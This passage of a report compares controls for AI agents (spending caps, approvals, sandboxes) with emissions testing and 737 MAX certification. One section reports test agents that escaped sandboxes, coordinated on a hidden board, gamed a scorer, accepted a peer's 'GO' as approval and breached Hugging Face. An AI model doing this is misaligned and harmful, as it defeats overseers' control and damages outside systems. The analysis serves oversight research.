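A company needs several such limits because each addresses a different problem. An agent can send 10,000 free emails without exceeding its budget, so it also needs a limit on messages per hour. A time limit ends a job in which the agent keeps repeating the same steps. Limits on copies are needed because agents can delegate work to other agents. If an agent may create three helpers, and each of those may create three more, one agent becomes 13.

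A company can delay an agent's irreversible actions or require separate approval for them. It might hold a payment for a day before the money leaves the account, or keep a deleted database recoverable for a month. It might also require someone other than the employee who gave the agent its task to approve a contract.

### A purchasing agent with a spending cap

Suppose a faulty purchasing agent places 30 orders a minute at up to €2,000 each. It could spend up to €60,000 a minute, or €300,000 if a person took five minutes to stop it. A daily cap of €20,000 would block further spending after ten full-price orders, or 20 seconds, even if nobody noticed the fault until the evening.

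| Control | Orders at €2,000 | Maximum spending that day |
|---|---|---|
| A person stops one agent after five minutes | 150 | €300,000 |
| One agent has a €20,000 cap | 10 | €20,000 |
| Ten agents have separate €20,000 caps | 100 | €200,000 |
| Ten agents share one €20,000 cap | 10 | €20,000 |

A spending cap limits the possible loss no matter how quickly anyone reacts. It is a clear case of a control that acts before most of the harm, but only if it covers total spending across all agents. Ten agents with separate €20,000 caps can spend €200,000 between them, and an agent that copies itself until there are 13 could spend €260,000 if each had its own cap.

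A program that enforces a shared cap also has to handle requests one at a time and set the money aside as it approves each order. Suppose the agents have spent €18,000 and all ten request €2,000 at the same moment. If the program compares every request with the old total, it will approve all ten and spending will reach €38,000. For a similar reason, the SEC wanted brokers to count orders when they sent them, without waiting for the resulting trades.

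How often the cap resets also matters. A fault that begins 20 seconds before midnight can use up two daily allowances of €20,000 in 40 seconds. If nobody notices the fault for 30 days, the agent can spend €600,000, twice what it could spend in five minutes without a cap. An additional monthly cap of €100,000 would stop the spending on the fifth day.

A delay would make the human stop useful again. If every order waits an hour before it goes to the supplier, a person who notices the fault after five minutes can cancel all 150 orders at no cost. Deliveries would be slower, which the company may accept for office chairs but not for urgent medical supplies.

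Spending caps can leave tasks half-finished. An agent organising a conference might book the hall and reach its limit before it books the catering. The designer has to plan for such cases, just as the designer of a chemical plant has to define its safe state. One option is to have the agent reserve the whole budget for a task before it starts.

### What law and guidance ask for

The EU AI Act would not normally require a company to limit a purchasing agent. Nannini and colleagues classify agents by what they do. One that screens job applicants is high-risk under the Act, while one that processes invoices and triggers payments usually is not, unless it also assesses people's creditworthiness. The stop-button duty in Article 14 and the other high-risk rules would therefore not apply to an ordinary purchasing agent. An investment firm that used similar software to buy shares would need automatic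 limits and a kill function under the EU's trading rules.

Companies have little official help in applying the Act to high-risk agents. The Act does not define "agent", and its call for built-in constraints is in a non-binding recital. Nannini and colleagues found that the AI Office, the European Commission body that helps enforce the Act, had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. The technical standard on AI cybersecurity, which should cover how to restrict an agent's privileges, was still a working draft.

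Guidance elsewhere is more specific but not binding. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority advises developers to apply least privilege to the tools each agent can use. China's industry ministry recommends the same principle and tells organisations not to let agents run with administrator rights. Perez notes that state AI laws in the United States require reports, assessments or disclosures, but do not grant powers to interrupt a running system.

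The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. Much therefore depends on what companies choose to do. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025, according to the report.

The guidance also works best when one organisation controls all the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, distinguish this case from agents meeting on a shared platform with agreed rules and agents meeting on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. They warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. For example, if a hundred companies' purchasing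 agents read the same rumour of a paper shortage and each orders an extra month's supply, they may cause the shortage even though every agent stays within its own cap.

### Harm within the limits

An envelope rules out certain actions but does not ensure that the rest are sensible. Luo and Leon-Garcia acknowledge that an agent can stay within its limits and still fail at its task. The purchasing agent might spend €19,000 on unneeded printer toner, or an approved supplier might hide text in its online catalogue that steers agents towards its most expensive products. In either case, the cap keeps the day's loss below €20,000.

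A cap does not protect against harm that has little to do with the quantity it limits. Suppose a company lets an AI agent email its suppliers, and the agent sends one bidder a file containing all the rival bids. The agent has spent nothing and sent only one email, to an approved address. A lower limit on emails would not help, because a single email is enough to leak the bids. The company would have to keep the file out of the agent's reach or have someone check attachments before they are sent.

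Harm can also build up through many permitted steps. If an agent gives one supplier 20% of its orders and raises that share by two percentage points a week, the supplier will have 72% of them after half a year, though no single order would look wrong. An envelope can in principle cover this, because Luo and Leon-Garcia define it over whole sequences of actions. But someone has to think of the pattern in advance, and the software has to keep a long enough record to detect it.

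Slow change in an agent's behaviour also creates a legal problem. Under the AI Act, a system may need a new assessment if it changes substantially after its provider has shown that it complies. Nannini and colleagues argue that the provider of an agent whose behaviour drifts needs to know when the change has become substantial. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace its drift.

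Companies also set limits too loose. A firm that normally spends €3,000 a day may need to spend €18,000 on one day each quarter, and set a cap of €20,000 so that nobody has to ask for an exception. On an ordinary day, the agent could waste €17,000 on top of normal spending without exceeding the cap. A cap of €5,000, with a temporary increase for the busy days, would be tighter but would take more work. Citigroup faced the same choice with its block on large baskets of shares.

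Approval requirements, like stop buttons, depend on a person keeping up with the agent. If an agent places 30 orders a minute and one in ten needs approval, a single reviewer has 20 seconds for each request and will probably start approving them without reading. To allow five minutes per request, the company could refer only 12 orders an hour, or one in 150, so the rule for selecting them would matter as much as the reviewer's judgement.

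The technical evidence does not establish how well reviewers perform. Luo and Leon-Garcia ran their prototype 150 times on three sample jobs, with deliberate faults in half the runs, but a script approved every request meant for a person. The runs show that software can pause for a decision, but not that the decision will be good. Zhu and Cai similarly argue that the presence of a takeover button does not prove that anyone has effective control.

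### Why a road is easier to bound

A car maker can list most of the conditions that matter to its vehicle, and even the surprises happen on a known street at a known speed. But nobody can draw up a useful list of the hazards for an agent that can browse the web and run its own code, because it may meet any of millions of services, with undiscovered software flaws and pages written to deceive it.

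The alternative is to list what the agent may do and block everything else. This suits narrow work. A purchasing agent with 40 approved suppliers, one ordering system and a budget has few permitted actions, so an engineer can consider how each might go wrong. Zhu and Cai suggest that an AI system running laboratory equipment may deserve more trust than a seemingly less consequential agent with unrestricted network access, if the laboratory system can perform only approved procedures and has physical interlocks.

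This approach works less well when tasks are open-ended. A programmer's agent may need to install unfamiliar software, read documentation anywhere on the web and run code that nobody has seen before. A short list of permissions would stop it from doing its job, but each permission the company adds can combine with the others in ways that are hard to foresee. For example, an agent that can both read private files and post on a public website can publish those files, even though each permission may be safe by itself.

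A more troubling difference between agents and vehicles is that a capable agent may look for gaps in its limits when it cannot finish its task, and hundreds of agents may share what they find. A car may misjudge where its approved domain ends, but its software does not look for ways to leave that domain.

### The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The agents worked on 898 exercises in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in a shared service they could use. They reached the internet and set up a message board.

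OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of this behaviour to exercises that may have been impossible, because agents without a solution looked for ways to cheat. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows the scale most clearly. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The roughly 1,200 agents involved exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The 700 that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They already knew how to produce the answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had found them.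 OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

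#### Who noticed, and who stopped it

In late May, during training, an internal OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who later handled the problem did not know how significant this was. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI's security staff repaired and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board and were reaching the internet again.

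Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI software that sorts security alerts. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the first hostile action to 9 July and the last to 13 July, after the security team cut network access. Hugging Face deserves most of the credit for stopping the intrusion, although many of the agents had already stopped acting early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish.

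Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on 16 July without identifying its source. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's systems came on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI's staff connected that activity to the attack.

OpenAI needed ten days from the alert to find every copy of the models, even though it owned them and controlled the computers. It halted the tests soon after the alert, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of experimental models mainly responsible. On 29 July they found another version still running and shut that down too.

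Automatic safeguards also hindered the defence. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' filters blocked its requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Its staff used a model on their own computers instead.

#### What failed in the envelope

The limits on internet access and communication were appropriate and would have prevented the attack if they had held. But they depended on a shared service with flaws that OpenAI did not know about. Once the agents had administrator rights over that service, they could in effect loosen their own limits. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that no single control is fully reliable and that companies need several that work independently. Safeguards in a chemical plant also need to work independently of one another.

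Approval also failed as a safeguard. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Requiring approval only restrains an agent if separate software verifies who gave it.

OpenAI also monitors many of its agents with AI models that read their written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run these monitors on the July tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This test favours the monitors, because OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitoring, but even a much later warning would have come before the agents' activity on OpenAI's systems raised the alarm.

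The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that agents from Anthropic and Meta also hacked outside companies during tests, after their developers had mistakenly given them internet access.

#### What changed afterwards

OpenAI is isolating its test environments more strictly. It also now requires monitoring of all training and tests in which models at or above a certain capability use tools. Severe alerts page researchers and security engineers, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person. Anthropic has built a monitor that automatically blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment.

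Whether 30 minutes is short enough depends on the harm. The agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first foothold at Hugging Face to administrator-level access across several groups of servers, so a pause after half an hour would have prevented most of the damage. But the uncapped purchasing agent could spend €1.8 million in half an hour.

### Who sets the limits, and who tests them

The organisation that runs an agent usually sets the agent's limits, just as a trading firm sets its own, and its staff are as tempted to loosen them. Luo and Leon-Garcia's rule that changes to limits need separate authorisation helps only if the authoriser has a reason to refuse. Outside regulated fields such as share trading, no authority routinely asks what an agent's limits are.

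Some of these limits would be fairly easy for an outsider to check. An inspector can test a spending cap by having an agent request an order one euro above it, and can repeat the test with ten agents at once. Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers begin with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. An inspector could also use this inventory to decide which limits to test.

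A sandbox is harder to check, because a failed escape attempt shows only that the tester did not find a way out. The software around the agent also changes constantly, and an update that looks harmless can open a gap. OpenAI is now investing in automated tests that use its own models to attack its isolation measures continuously. Repeated testing is sensible, as it is for a shutdown valve, but OpenAI is still testing its own safeguards.

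The outside investigation of the July incident had a narrow scope. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They noted that, apart from the removals the report identifies, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, lists the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach and OpenAI's planned remedies among the questions outside their remit. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word on whether the new limits will hold.

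## Two approvals that failed: Volkswagen's diesel engines and the Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators approved Volkswagen's diesel cars and Boeing's 737 MAX before they went on sale, and each approval relied on a false premise. Volkswagen's cars met the pollution limit in the laboratory but not on the road, because the company had programmed them to detect the test. An automatic function on the 737 MAX could wrongly push the nose down, and Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would correct this almost at once.

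European regulators later fixed the emissions test by measuring cars on the road, and independent measurements suggest that the fix worked. Two crashes that killed 346 people exposed the fault in the 737 MAX.

### A test that software could recognise

A pollution limit for cars, set in grams per mile, is a performance standard. The pollutant in the Volkswagen case was nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog.

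Regulators required the same test for every model to treat all makers alike. A technician puts the car on rollers in a laboratory and drives it through a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. The main American schedule covers about 11 miles in half an hour of driving. It is public, so engineers know in advance how fast the car will be going at every second.

That also makes the test easy to detect. On rollers, the wheels turn but the steering wheel stays still, and the speed follows the published pattern. Volkswagen's software used readings such as steering position, speed, running time and air pressure to tell when the car was being tested. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's summary, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the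 permitted NOx.

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars, model years 2009 to 2016, in the United States. *10 years after Dieselgate* (2025), a fact sheet from the research organisation International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), puts the worldwide total at nearly 11 million.

American law already banned such software, under the name "defeat device". The Justice Department's 2017 plea agreement with Volkswagen describes how approval worked. The manufacturer applied to EPA with its own test results and had to describe and justify every feature that altered the emission controls. EPA issued the certificates based on what Volkswagen's employees told it. The ban therefore depended on companies to disclose their own violations.

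### Three cars on American roads

The ICCT paid West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted in ordinary driving. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on highways, in cities and up and down mountain roads in California. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. California's regulator tested two of the cars in its laboratory, and WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified those two as Volkswagens.

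| Car | NOx on the road | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Second Volkswagen | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| Car from another maker | Within the limit, except about 10 times in the hills | Not tested |

The third car makes the result more convincing because it used the same type of exhaust treatment as the second Volkswagen and stayed within the limit on most routes. Neither the instruments nor the technology could therefore easily explain Volkswagen's figures. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against generalising from three cars. The work was also cheap, with a contract worth about $69,000 according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

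The study led EPA and the California regulator to investigate, as DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* recounts. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's repeat tests still showed too much NOx. The regulators then made clear they would not approve the company's 2016 diesel models without an explanation. Volkswagen admitted the truth in September 2015, 16 months after the study. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

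### Tighter limits and dirtier cars in Europe

Tests by the German, French and British governments found similar software in many other makes of diesel car, although the ICCT notes that the authorities did not consider it illegal at the time.

The European NOx limit for diesel cars fell in stages from 500 to 80 milligrams per kilometre, according to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. Yet for a long time each new generation of diesels emitted more NOx on the road than the last, according to TU Dresden (2025), which drew on roadside measurements. A performance standard can thus become a control in name only if manufacturers have to meet it only in a laboratory.

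ICCT estimated in 2025 that 16 million vehicles still on European and British roads had emissions that suggested a banned device. It also cites a projection that excess NOx from suspect vehicles will cause 205,000 early deaths between 2009 and 2050. That figure comes from a model and includes cars that no authority has shown to be illegal, but even a much smaller toll would exceed that of any accident described so far.

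### Moving the test onto the road

In 2017 the EU added an on-road test to the laboratory one. The car carries a portable analyser and drives for 90 to 120 minutes in ordinary traffic, in town, on country roads and on a motorway. Because traffic, weather and drivers vary, engineers cannot tune the car to a known sequence of speeds.

The EU did not at first require cars to meet the laboratory limit on the road. It multiplied the limit by a "conformity factor", partly because portable instruments are less accurate and partly to give makers time to redesign their engines. The factor fell in steps:

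| New models approved from | Permitted multiple of the limit | NOx allowed on the road |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

The first step was weak, since it let new diesels emit more than twice the official limit in real driving. But many older diesels emitted several times the limit, so makers still had to change their designs. The on-road test has applied to all new cars in the EU since 2019, and the ICCT reports that India, China, South Korea and Japan have adopted versions of it.

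Software might still detect an on-road test, perhaps from the weight of the equipment, and the rules exclude extreme temperatures and altitudes, so a maker could weaken emissions controls in those conditions. A week after it accused Volkswagen, EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices and told makers that it might use driving patterns outside the standard test. An unannounced test is harder for software to recognise, which is also relevant to AI models that can tell when someone is testing them.

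### What happened to real emissions

The best check is one that neither the maker nor the approval authority runs. In *Detected or not?*, Yang, Rushton and Tate analysed 359,502 roadside measurements of cars in Poland, Italy, the Czech Republic and Switzerland between 2021 and 2023. The instruments, which can work without the driver's knowledge, shine light through the exhaust of passing cars and calculate the amount of NOx from how much light the gas absorbs.

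Diesels approved with the on-road test emitted so little NOx that the instruments could often barely detect it. Yang and colleagues estimated the detection limit by measuring electric and petrol-hybrid cars, which emit almost no NOx, and treating the variation in their readings as noise. In Milan, the typical new diesel emitted 0.1 grams of NOx per kilogram of fuel, below the 1.05 grams that the instrument could reliably detect.

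For a car that burns six litres of diesel per 100 km, that detection threshold equals about 50 mg/km, below the legal limit of 80 mg/km. In cold weather in Krakow, the threshold was 3.78 grams, or about 190 mg/km, so a single reading there could not show whether a car met the limit. The result is therefore stronger for groups of cars than for individual ones.

The timing suggests that the on-road test was responsible for the improvement. The 80 mg limit dates from 2014 and stayed the same when the test was introduced three years later, but cars approved after that emitted less than those approved in between. *Highly disaggregated particulate and gaseous vehicle emission factors* (Farren et al., 2025) credits on-road testing with greatly speeding up the use of effective exhaust treatment. The scandal, lawsuits and cheaper technology probably helped too.

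The evidence also doesn't show that the cars will stay clean. Yang and colleagues mostly report the most common level of emissions in each group, which is little help in detecting a few very dirty cars. The newest diesels were also only a few years old when measured. Among older models, emissions were highest in the most recent Swiss measurements, possibly because the cars' emission controls had worn out.

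Europe's next set of rules, Euro 7, addresses ageing by requiring cars to stay within the emissions limits for up to 160,000 km or eight years, according to To Vima's *EU Euro 7 Emissions Rules Set New Limits for Vehicles*. RAC's *Euro 7 emissions standard* states that the rules have applied to new models since 29 November 2026 and will cover all new cars and vans a year later. Energynomics reports that they keep the Euro 6 exhaust limits for cars but set stricter requirements for particles. They focus on brakes, tyres and batteries, according to Euronews' *New cars to comply with European law regulating tyres and brakes* (2026).

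A 2026 document from the Council of the European Union also lists on-board monitoring of a car's emissions among the approval requirements. This could reveal worn parts much sooner than a periodic inspection. But the maker writes the monitoring software, just as Volkswagen wrote the software that detected the test, so roadside measurements will still be useful. The Commission has proposed that EU countries use roadside measurements to screen at least 30% of their registered vehicles.

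### The function that pushed the nose down

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier versions of the 737, which first flew in the 1960s. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that the new engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a steep angle to the air. Boeing added software to counter this, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor's reading of that angle passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down, without input from the pilots.

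The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down even though the aircraft was flying normally. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the false reading continued, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds, where a small movement of the tail has a large effect. It later extended the system to low speeds and raised the maximum tail movement in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. After a revision in March 2016, a year before the aircraft's approval, Boeing had pilots reassess the danger in a simulator and left its hazard rating unchanged.

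### What the safety assessment assumed about pilots

Aircraft makers rate each possible fault by how serious its effects would be. The rating determines how rare the fault must be, much as a safety integrity level does for a chemical plant's shutdown system. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Engineers commonly take "major" to allow one fault in 100,000 flight hours, and "catastrophic" to allow one in a billion.

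The lower rating was justified only if pilots almost always corrected the fault. Engineers estimate the accident rate at a chemical plant by multiplying the fault rate by the operator's failure rate. By the same calculation, with one fault in 100,000 hours, crews could fail to correct only one fault in 10,000 if crashes were to stay below one in a billion hours. Britain's HSE lets chemical companies claim at best one failure in a hundred for an operator. Boeing did not estimate a failure rate for crews in its assessment. A joint study by industry and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves American aircraft, had found in 2002 that no method existed for doing so.

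Boeing instead assumed that pilots would notice the movement, counter it with the ordinary controls and, if it persisted, follow a memorised procedure to switch off the tail's electric motor. Unlike Volkswagen's concealment of its software, this assumption followed FAA guidance, which allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would take "immediate action", in practice a response within about four seconds.

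The simulator tests could not reveal the weakness in it because Boeing moved the simulated tail as MCAS would have, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that would cause the movement. In a real aircraft, the false reading also sets off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and warnings about airspeed and altitude. Airline crews would therefore face several confusing symptoms at once, instead of the one clear symptom Boeing's pilots faced in the simulator.

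A congressional investigation found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not pass this warning on to the FAA.

### Three flights with the same kind of fault

The day before the first crash, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia took off in a 737 MAX whose left sensor read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down several times before the captain switched off the tail's motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight. After landing, he reported several of the warnings to an engineer, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

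On 29 October 2018, a different crew met the same fault in the same aircraft. They countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes but did not switch off the motor. They did not fully reverse its last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add an explanation of the fault to the flight manual and tell pilots to leave the motor off once they had switched it off, so it was still relying on the crew to handle the fault. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX failed shortly after take-off. The crew discussed the cut-off switches and appear to have used them, but by then the tail was forcing the nose down so strongly that they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before impact they seem to have restored power to the motor. MCAS activated again and the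 aircraft dived into the ground, killing 157 people.

Pilots saved one of the three flights, and even that crew did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Critics of the crews point to mistakes on the other two flights. The NTSB accepts that training and experience affect how pilots respond, but argues that a well-designed aircraft limits the consequences of human error. The cut-off switches worked once, but they were far too unreliable to justify the rating that depended on them.

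### The grounding and the redesign

After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a correction to MCAS the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. They assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds. With the one-in-ten failure rate that HSE assumes for an ordinary operator, the same calculation would have given about 150 crashes. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

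China grounded its 737 MAX fleet the day after the second crash, and European authorities followed a day later. The FAA issued its own order on 13 March, 135 days after the Lion Air crash. A grounding order is a human stop, but it works over days and doesn't depend on a frightened crew finding the right switch. Regulators also didn't have to wait for the investigation to finish. If the FAA had grounded the fleet in November, when it already knew that a false sensor reading could activate MCAS, the second crash would not have happened.

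The order stayed in force for 20 months. In the redesign described in FAA (2021), MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree substantially. It moves the tail only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always counter the movement by pulling on the control column. Pilots must also train for the fault in a simulator. Boeing and the FAA improved the human backstop as well, but the aircraft no longer depends on it after a single sensor fault.

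The NTSB's seven recommendations went beyond MCAS. The agency asked the FAA to make manufacturers of other airliners consider every warning a crew might face when the manufacturers assume that pilots will respond quickly. It also asked the FAA to develop ways of testing such assumptions, to require displays that help pilots find the most urgent action, and to tell foreign regulators, because they may have approved aircraft on similar assumptions.

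### Who did the checking

Both approvals came before sale, when they could have prevented all of the harm, but neither authority had independent evidence on the point that mattered. The EPA relied on Volkswagen's description of its software. The FAA relied partly on Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf, and by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

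Delegation is practical because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could not hire enough people to repeat their work. But these employees had to judge their own employer's product, and in a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure. Boeing also had a financial reason to play down MCAS, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million an aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA's training requirements group about the extension of MCAS to low speeds.

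According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the congressional report blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and Republican members called it partisan, as Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported. That dispute does not affect the NTSB's criticism of the assumptions about pilots.

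Measuring performance in service, which fixed the emissions rules, would have helped less with the 737 MAX. Every car emits pollutants on every journey, so an outsider with a roadside instrument can check thousands in a day. False MCAS activations were rare, and the first ones in airline service came only a day before the first crash. To find such faults, a regulator has to rely on reports of near misses and on tests that reproduce the whole failure with pilots who do not know what to expect.

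Congress changed the delegation system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act on its behalf at companies such as Boeing, though they still work for the manufacturer. Manufacturers must also disclose more about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command.

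## Testing AI systems before release

Volkswagen and Boeing each needed an authority's approval before they could sell their products, but many companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU will only have to assess the systems themselves. In the United States, developers of the most powerful models voluntarily let the government test their models, and lawmakers are considering proposals to make testing compulsory.

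A test that finds a fault before release can prevent all the harm the fault would cause, which a stop button can rarely do. But passing a test is weak evidence that a system has no rare failures, and it is weaker still if the AI model can recognise the test or cheat on it.

### Who assesses a high-risk system

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use. The provider compiles technical documentation, checks the system against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration that it complies, and attaches the CE mark. For some systems, a notified body, which is an outside organisation approved by a national authority, must carry out an examination first.

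| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most uses in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking | The provider |
| Biometric uses in Annex III, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the official standards; otherwise an outside body |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product specifies, often an outside body |

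The provider of a hiring tool assesses its own product. It has to keep the documentation for ten years and show it to the authorities on request, but no outsider has to see it before employers start using the tool. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes the assessment as one of three linked controls, along with monitoring after sale and a new assessment when the system changes substantially. If the provider's first assessment is poor, monitoring has to catch the problems it missed.

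Outside assessors are also scarce. Nannini and colleagues found that EU countries had designated no notified bodies under the Act by early 2026. For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) interviewed companies and civil society groups about the Act and recorded limited capacity at notified bodies as one of the problems.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout its life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must resist attacks such as tampering with its training data. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points out that the Act imposes a direct legal duty of accuracy only on high-risk systems.

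The Act does not set a required level of accuracy. The provider chooses how to measure accuracy and states the result in the instructions for use. The choice of measure can matter more than the result. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 benefit claims are fraudulent. A tool that never flags anyone is right 99% of the time but catches no fraud. Another tool catches 90 of the frauds but also flags 495 honest claimants. It is right only 95% of the time, and about 85% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong, but an agency might still prefer it. A provider could truthfully declare either accuracy figure without revealing how much fraud the tool catches or how many honest claimants it flags.

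China has set numerical standards for when chatbots and similar services should refuse to answer. According to *Regulatory Markets*, a technical committee under the country's standards administration requires developers to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. This is a performance standard in the strict sense, and an inspector could check it in an afternoon. But it is loose, because a model could answer 25 of the 500 forbidden questions and still pass, and developers could make the test easier since they write the questions themselves.

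### Why late standards delayed the law

The EU leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows such a standard after the EU has cited it in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may use another method but has to justify it from scratch. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that most providers will follow the standards, because experience with other products suggests that the alternatives cost more and take longer.

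The standards bodies missed their original target of 2025, so providers would have had to declare that their systems complied without any finished standard to measure them against. Cooley, a law firm, gives this as the main reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) assessed a system that reads emotions from faces, using a catalogue of checks from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The assessment was useful as an evaluation but had no legal standing, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard. A certificate for a company's management of AI would not have been enough either, since it covers the organisation and not the product.

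Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, found few concrete methods for turning the Act's requirements into checks an assessor could carry out, and proposed their own. The standards bodies aimed to finish their standards by the end of 2026, and let six of the most delayed drafts skip a final vote. According to Nannini and colleagues, the standard on accuracy and robustness was still a confidential working draft in early 2026. If that standard only tells providers how to choose and report a metric, each provider will still set its own pass mark.

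Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, object in *Regulatory Markets* to leaving such choices to standards bodies at all. Their example is an international standard on AI bias that offers engineers a set of statistical measures. Courts and legislatures have argued for decades about what counts as discrimination, and the public can hold them to account for their answers, but engineers on a committee have no such mandate. This objection is a good one for questions like how many honest claimants a fraud detector may flag, but it has less force for technical questions, such as how many tests it takes to measure that number.

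### When a changed system needs a new assessment

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change made after sale that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, the provider can describe the expected changes in advance so that they do not count as substantial modifications.

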